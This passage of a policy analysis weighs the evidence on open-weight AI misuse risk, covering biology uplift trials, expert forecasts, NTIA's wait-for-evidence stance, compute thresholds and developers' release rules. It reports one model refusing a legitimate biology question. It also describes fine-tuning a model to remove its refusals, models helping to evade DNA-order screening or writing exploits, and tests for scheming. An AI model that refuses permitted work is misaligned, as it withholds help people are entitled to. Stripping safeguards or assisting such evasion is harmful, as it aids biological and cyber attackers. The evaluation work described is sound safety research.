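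Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open models. Because the rating is relative, it does not show whether open models as a group have become dangerous. Reflection AI also cautions that the test scores do not establish how much a model would help someone in the laboratory.

Written tests also offer less reassurance than they once did. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer reveal anything new about what models can do. Models' recent gains have come on the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

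### A laboratory trial with novices

A correct answer may be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

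Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

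Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. By pooling the results, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

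So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result does count against the much larger effects that many people feared.

The trial included no open-weight models, but its filters were off, so its results are a reasonable guide to what an open model of the same ability would do with its safeguards removed.

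The outcome surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
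| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. In the earlier survey, experts had underestimated the models' knowledge, expecting AI to need at least five more years to match virologists on a written test. This time they greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

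### Why the novices failed

One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot supply. The trial partly supports this, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. If this were the whole explanation, better models would not help much.

But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench was up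 to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The higher figure, 41%, probably overstates the novices' ability, because people who recognized bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task, twice as many as did.

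Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) add, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is informative but not an experiment. The trial partly supports their claim, since more than half of the novices without AI models grew human cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher.

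Results are clearer when the whole task is done on a screen. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with an online one by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in which novices with AI models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without them. The novices with models still did worse than the models alone, so they didn't make full use of the models' abilities. People with more training may use them better. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 without one, although none of their plans was fully workable. An expert who needs only a little help may be a more realistic threat than a novice, but nobody has run a laboratory trial on experts comparable to Active Site's.

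Such trials are slow. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, reports that it cost $1.9 million, that a four-person team took more than a year to set it up, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The author proposes running a trial about twice a year, with written tests in between. This schedule is acceptable for closed models, because a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but the author notes that it fails for releases that nobody can reverse.

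In principle, the capability lag could solve this problem, since researchers could test a closed model and publish the results before an open one caught up. In this case, the results came too late. By the time the trial ended in August 2025, OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of biological troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The trial's results appeared six months later.

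### Developers' biological safeguards

Developers of closed models added safeguards without waiting for trials. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe without them. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), by April 2026 Anthropic was screening conversations in real time, Google DeepMind had set formal thresholds for high-risk abilities, and OpenAI had tightened its rules on sensitive topics. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons.

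These decisions show what developers could not rule out, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that their models were dangerous. Anthropic has said it may soon be unable to rule out the next level either. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

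The safeguards themselves need testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a version of OpenAI's newest closed model with its outer filters off. The model's abilities in biology were high but not sharply higher than those of earlier models. However, it rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every time, though such a correction would not last in an open model.

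Strict safeguards also inconvenience legitimate scientists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a question about removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-model answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question graded by one person is weak evidence of quality, but the example shows why a biologist might switch to open models, and someone with worse intentions could do the same.

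### Marking the capability claims

Amodei's forecast looks accurate if "the missing pieces" means specialist knowledge, which is how he described Anthropic's research, because o3 was beating most virologists a few months before his window opened. If the phrase means everything a non-expert needs to do the work, the best evidence from inside the window is the Active Site trial, which counts against the forecast. But the trial covered only the window's first weeks, and the models of 2026 give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing after the window closed, still described trials with newer models as future work.

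The forecast applied only if guardrails were not put in place. Developers of closed models did add them, so that part of the forecast is largely void. The condition held for open models, so the fair test is whether an open model could fill in all the missing pieces by July 2026. Open models were at least close on knowledge, but nobody has published a test that settles the question of practical success.

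Even with an agreed outcome, "a substantial risk" is too vague to score. If Amodei meant 30%, his Brier penalty would be 0.49 if the capability arrived and 0.09 if it did not. If he meant 60%, the penalties would be 0.16 and 0.36.

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts expected AI to match virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. This is the clearest result in the debate about biological risk, because the survey named the test and a passing mark. The condition was easy to check partly because it left out the difficult question of what people can do with the answers.

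Greenblatt gave no date for his threshold, but he estimated about a 35% chance that o3, properly used, was already above it. Open models have since become much better at biology, so by the same reasoning an open model is now more likely to have passed the threshold. Nobody has agreed on a test that would show this, and Anthropic's standard of being unable to rule something out cannot serve as one.

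### Marking the harm claims

Amodei made no scorable claim about harm, since he said only that more people could become able to mount an attack.

The condition for the survey's 1.5% forecast came true before 2026, so the forecast can no longer become void and will resolve at the end of 2028. It covers any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, whether or not AI played a part. An epidemic caused by an accident at a laboratory that never used AI might therefore count in the forecast's favour. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, that would hardly count against the forecast, which gives that outcome a 98.5% chance. The survey's 0.4% forecast will probably be void, because it applies only if governments require frontier models to be closed.

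A later survey casts doubt on the 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about the laboratory trial, they also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. o3 had already matched the virologists by then, so the earlier experts' reasoning implied an answer of about 1.5%. The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The forecasts varied widely, with a quarter at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%.

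The two panels were different, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. But experts who imagine AI matching virologists may also picture AI having become useful in many other ways. When a model actually passed the test, the world looked much as it had before, which may have made the test seem less important. A conditional forecast shows what people expect to believe once the condition is met, which may differ from what they actually believe then.

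Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. The median of those estimates was 0.7%.

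Waiting to see what happens would tell us almost nothing about whether Greenblatt's harm estimate is right, but its assumptions are easier to check. A trial could measure how much an open model raises an amateur's chance of success, and investigators could count how many people attempt biological attacks.

The forecasts about the trial itself are the most likely to be scored clearly soon. The median forecaster expects 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial with models from 2026, and 11% with models from 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that both figures are too low.

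## The 2024 US decision to monitor open weights and wait for evidence

Many opponents of limits on open weights ask for evidence of harm before any restriction, and a US government agency took the same position in July 2024. These opponents make no forecast about future models, but their demand contains the conditional claim that governments should restrict weights if the evidence passes some level.

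The level depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a needless restriction costs C, failing to restrict a dangerous model costs H, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restriction is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless restriction, a 10% chance of harm is enough to justify restricting. Someone who would restrict only when 90% sure is giving the needless restriction nine times the weight of the harm. Few people who ask for more evidence would put it that way, and some expect better evidence soon. But calling evidence "sufficient" requires some view of how bad each mistake would be.

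### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues tried to specify what would count as good evidence. They adapted six steps from threat analysis in computer security and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Step | Answer for automated vulnerability detection, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws |
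| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all |
| 3. Existing defences | Defenders run similar tools, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risk | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
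| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, invest in using them and do not lose their position as models improve |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low at the time. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect. A developer can monitor requests to a closed model, but may not be able to tell a criminal from a security engineer when both ask for the same thing.

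The fourth answer is weak evidence, because attackers could have succeeded with an open model without anyone finding out. The sixth answer makes the whole analysis a conditional prediction that the added risk will stay low if defenders keep their advantage. Kapoor and colleagues deserve credit for stating that condition, but they set no date or measure for checking it.

The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and found that open models already added considerable risk. People had fine-tuned image models to depict particular victims, and there were several documented incidents. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, so it was unrealistic to stop them spreading.

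Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their grading, Gopal and colleagues' paper on pandemic agents lacked four steps: the existing risk, evidence of added risk, the ease of defence, and the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk. Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model, since the framework has no way of weighing added risk against benefits.

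### What NTIA recommended

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, carried out this work and received 332 comments. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), nine months after the order.

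NTIA used a strict version of marginal risk. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future open models than for those already public. The last condition makes sense for a ban, which cannot recall weights that people already have. But each release resets the baseline, which can hide growth in the total risk. NTIA saw part of this problem, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

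NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised against restricting weights "for currently available systems", in the words of the accompanying fact sheet. Later harm could not prove the finding about evidence wrong, because it was a judgement about the evidence in mid-2024. NTIA also wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, which was easier to prove wrong. The RAND and OpenAI studies of that year were less conclusive than that claim, because they did not find a significant benefit but could not rule out a benefit.

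NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, rather than restrict open weights now. Officials would start by auditing leading closed models, since open models were likely to have similar abilities within months or years. They would then choose indicators of each risk and compare them with thresholds. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government should consider restricting weights or intervening in another way, such as controlling the materials a weapon requires.

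NTIA left the thresholds for others to set. An appendix gives an example for the risk that AI enables more people to build a weapon. Officials would assess how much training a person needs to build it with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. Restricting models would always be an option if an average adult or a hobbyist could build the weapon, and never if only someone with a specialised doctorate could. If a person would need a master's degree, restriction would be an option unless the materials are heavily regulated.

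NTIA presented this as a template, not a proposal, which is a pity because researchers could test such a threshold. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, with participants at several levels of training, would help show how much training users of a given model need.

NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models, when restriction would do little good. It also wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them. It still favored waiting, arguing that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to judge the risks.

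### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The 2023 US order and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds in training compute, because developers can check it before a model is finished and can be tested. The order required developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and open models lose some exemptions that apply below it. Neither rule banned the release of weights for models above its threshold.

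A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Meta released the weights a week before NTIA published its report. This was also one of the models whose poliovirus instructions Brent and McKelvey later judged accurate. If they were right, it had a dangerous ability at less than half the compute that would have triggered a report to the US government.

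The number of parameters is an even rougher guide. The US order defined the "dual-use foundation models" it covered as having at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to qualify, beat Llama 2 70B, which did qualify, on several tests. Meta had trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, so by the same formula their compute was similar, at 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

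Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the training that follows the main run. A rule that counted only the main run's compute would have treated the two models alike. Specialised models can be risky while still small, and NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Conversely, an enormous model trained on text without any virology would exceed the compute threshold but contain little information about viruses. NTIA regarded compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, which is a reasonable use for it.

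The US threshold lasted less than 15 months, because President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which required security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are asked to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

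This is a capability threshold, but outsiders cannot use it to score a prediction because the test is secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the order for letting the National Security Agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

### What the monitoring has produced

NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to do much of the testing. The Trump administration re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By December 2026, NIST had announced CAISI assessments of several DeepSeek models (including V4 Pro), GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all developed by Chinese companies. GLM-5.3 was the model at the centre of the 2026 cyber case.

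Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing the model three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's overall abilities are similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and that its cyber abilities are similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, and it never refused. CAISI ran its tests with the model's trained refusals intact, but acknowledged that users could remove them.

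CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their test results for Kimi K3 before the weights came out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

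The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the best models were able to run code of their choice using about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any.

Kimi K3's weights later became public. Nobody had published a threshold to compare the test results with, so no one can say whether they should have led to action. In its main findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI ranked the models against others but did not say what level would be unacceptable or recommend any restriction. A US ban on releasing weights would not have bound Moonshot or Z.ai in any case. NTIA had warned that the risks would persist if other countries kept releasing weights, but suggested that the government could still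 make hosting sites remove restricted models.

NTIA also asked the government to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". Recent estimates differ by subject. According to Digital Today, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI found the overall gap widening. For cyber abilities, UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. NTIA took nine months to write its report. At that pace, a government that began work when a closed model gained a new cyber ability would still be writing its advice when an open model caught up.

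The monitoring itself is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from early November, reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, which critics feared would politicise the findings.

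By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Later that month it issued a draft for comment, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The consultation runs until February 2027, so the government was still working out how to measure some of the evidence more than two years after NTIA advised waiting for it.

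### How much evidence is enough

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, makes a fuller case for waiting. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not reduce it. Banks, security firms and companies that sell synthetic DNA can block misuse at later stages. Restriction would also leave businesses and researchers dependent on a few large firms for a technology they increasingly need. The essay therefore says that evidence for any restriction should meet "a minimum threshold of confidence", and points out that experts disagree widely about several of the gravest risks.

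The essay is right that a probability based on good data deserves more trust than a guess, but it does not specify how much confidence would be enough. A 5% chance of disaster implies the same expected harm whether it comes from careful measurement or from a guess. Further research is more likely to change the guess, which is a good reason to do the research, but this does not settle whether developers should release the model in the meantime.

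Özcan and colleagues had argued a month earlier against always waiting for evidence. They wrote that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake", because people might discover that a model was dangerous only after someone had misused it. They would allow release only with credible evidence that developers can effectively reduce the risks. This position also has an unstated threshold. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a strict regulator could decide that no capable model qualifies, while a lenient one could accept almost any.

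Because a release is permanent, delay can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 10, with a 10% chance of also causing harm worth 50. The expected value of releasing it now is 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5. Waiting six months would reduce the benefits to 9. If testing in that time shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the developer releases it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. But if the tests reveal nothing and the developer releases it anyway, the expected value is 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

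The case for delaying a release depends on whether the delay produces evidence. NTIA feared that restrictions would prevent research, and some questions, such as how outsiders might modify a model, are hard to study without its weights. But the Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can learn much about cyber risk within a week, before the weights are public. Laboratory trials in biology take far longer, so a short delay would help there only if researchers had already tested a comparable closed model.

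There is more agreement about testing than about restriction. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require independent tests before release, and Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Neither names a test result that should stop a developer from releasing the weights.

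## Developers' own thresholds for releasing weights

Several developers have written rules for deciding when to keep a model's weights private. In such a rule, the developer predicts that releasing a model with some dangerous ability would do too much harm, and promises to act on this conditional prediction without waiting to see whether it is true.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described commitments in which a developer promises that if a model has a stated capability, stated protections will be in place. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or even its development. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would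 have to make sure that consumers could not easily get such help from it.

People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. Restrictions then burden nobody until a test shows they are needed. The 2023 dispute over current and future models would have mattered less if both sides had agreed on a test beforehand.

The developer of a closed model can keep such a promise by filtering and monitoring requests, but a developer who plans to release a model's weights can usually keep it only by withholding them.

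A commitment is easier to score than a prediction of harm. It is void if no model reaches the threshold. If one does, people can find out whether the developer took the promised action, and they don't have to wait years to see if a catastrophe happens. But if the developer keeps a promise to withhold the weights, the prediction behind that promise remains untested, because people never learn what the release would have caused.

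The developer that sets a threshold usually also runs the test, and so decides whether the condition has been met. A developer that tests badly or not at all can truthfully say it knows of no model above its threshold. Even when a developer tests honestly, the result can be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 60 points, a model's true ability corresponds to 62, and results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4. The model has a 31% chance of scoring below 60 on a single run. If the developer runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to 67%. A good rule would therefore specify the number of runs and which result counts.

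### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested whether an attacker could train the model to that level. Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do by modifying it.

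In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker by training a nearly finished version of the model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They skipped the framework's third category, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to High in that category.

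The training cut refusals to almost zero while preserving the model's general abilities. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

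The extra training did little to improve cybersecurity performance. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The team tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

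OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that was no better than o3 overall should be below High too. This argument depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. In July 2025, OpenAI had begun to treat another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the High threshold. The Active Site trial later gave OpenAI some support by finding no clear benefit for novices, though it was too small to rule one out.

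OpenAI also used a relative threshold. It could do little to correct a mistake after release, so it gave more weight than usual to how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They had not retrained the other models as they had gpt-oss, so if anything they overestimated gpt-oss's lead.

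The paper warns against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". It adds that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Without a date, a claim that something "might" happen can't be scored, but the warning has held up well in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The simulations differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

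OpenAI did most of the measuring itself, but it brought in SecureBio, and anyone can download gpt-oss and test it again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. If a trial showed that a retrained gpt-oss gave novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, OpenAI's assessment would be wrong, but that would not prove that it had knowingly broken its rule. OpenAI would break the rule most clearly if it rated a model High and published the weights anyway, without safeguards that survive release.

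The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's requirements for a High model can therefore depend on what its competitors do, even though the definition of High is fixed.

### Meta's three levels

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, when it was the best-known American developer of open-weight models. The framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It starts from catastrophic scenarios, such as a fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and sorts models by how much they would help someone carry one out.

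| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Release it with suitable safeguards |
| High | Give significant help, but not enough to carry the scenario out | Keep it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry the scenario out, in a way that safeguards could not prevent | Stop development |

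Meta's commitment is clearer than the one Seger and colleagues asked for in 2023, because it ties each level of risk to a decision. Meta, an open-weight developer, also accepted in writing that some models should stay private. But the levels describe real-world outcomes, and Meta did not say which test scores would correspond to them. In the Active Site trial, for example, the AI group did better on most of the individual steps but no better at finishing. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether that help was "significant".

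The word "uniquely" makes Meta's risk levels depend partly on what attackers can already do without the model. If hackers can already use another public model to take over a corporate network, a new model with the same ability arguably does not uniquely enable the attack. Meta would then have grounds for placing the new model below critical, even though an attacker could do the same damage with it.

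Meta chose the tests, judged the results and kept the right to update the framework. An outsider could be sure of a breach only with evidence that Meta had rated a model high or critical and released it anyway, which would probably require a leak. A damaging attack using a Meta model would be weaker evidence, since Meta could have assessed the model in good faith and been wrong. The commitment may matter less than it did, because Meta has since become more guarded about openness and kept its Muse Spark model closed.

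### Thinking Machines and staged release

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has a looser rule. Under *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company considers whether a model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" around it is ready before releasing it. To judge safety, it tests which harmful tasks the model can do, how easily people can use it, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. Readiness concerns defences, such as organisations' ability to fix their software early and detect attacks in progress.

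As with the thresholds Tse and colleagues proposed, a model might therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next, for example because companies had become faster at installing software fixes. But Thinking Machines does not say how it would measure readiness. It could have named the share of important systems that must receive a fix within a month.

When the answers are uncertain, the company proposes to widen access in stages. It might first offer the model through a monitored service, let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, or give it to vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". This would give defenders time to work with the model while the company can still withdraw it.

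During a staged release, defenders have good reason to try the monitored model, but attackers who can download a slightly weaker one have good reason to avoid it. Seeing little misuse on a monitored service is therefore weak evidence that releasing the weights would be harmless. Stages can also be short, as with Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, and few organisations can improve their defences much in that time.

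Thinking Machines published this approach on 31 July 2026, after releasing the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, retrained the model to find its worst-case abilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

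Thinking Machines Lab wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient" for release, because a model can add risk in other ways. Inkling handles images and audio as well as text, and is easy to customise. Either feature might help someone misuse abilities that other open models already have, so the company considered these features separately.

Using outside testers is a strength, but the company still decides what their results mean. It sets no fixed limit and expects its judgements to change as evidence comes in. Although that flexibility is sensible for a young company with little experience of releasing models, it makes the rule very hard to break. Releasing weights without testing them would be a breach, but releasing a dangerous model after testing it would look like a disagreement about what "material" means.

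### DeepSeek's levels and safety margin

DeepSeek, whose R1 made it one of the best-known open-weight developers, published a 12-page summary of its release policy on 3 December 2026. The company restated its commitment to open weights but said some models would have to meet extra conditions. Approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to release its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model with an unremarkable overall score can therefore face strict conditions because of its abilities in biology.

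| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, lasting safeguards where possible, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, and approval by the committee |

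DeepSeek may not release the weights of an L3 model unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin. This margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek takes from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

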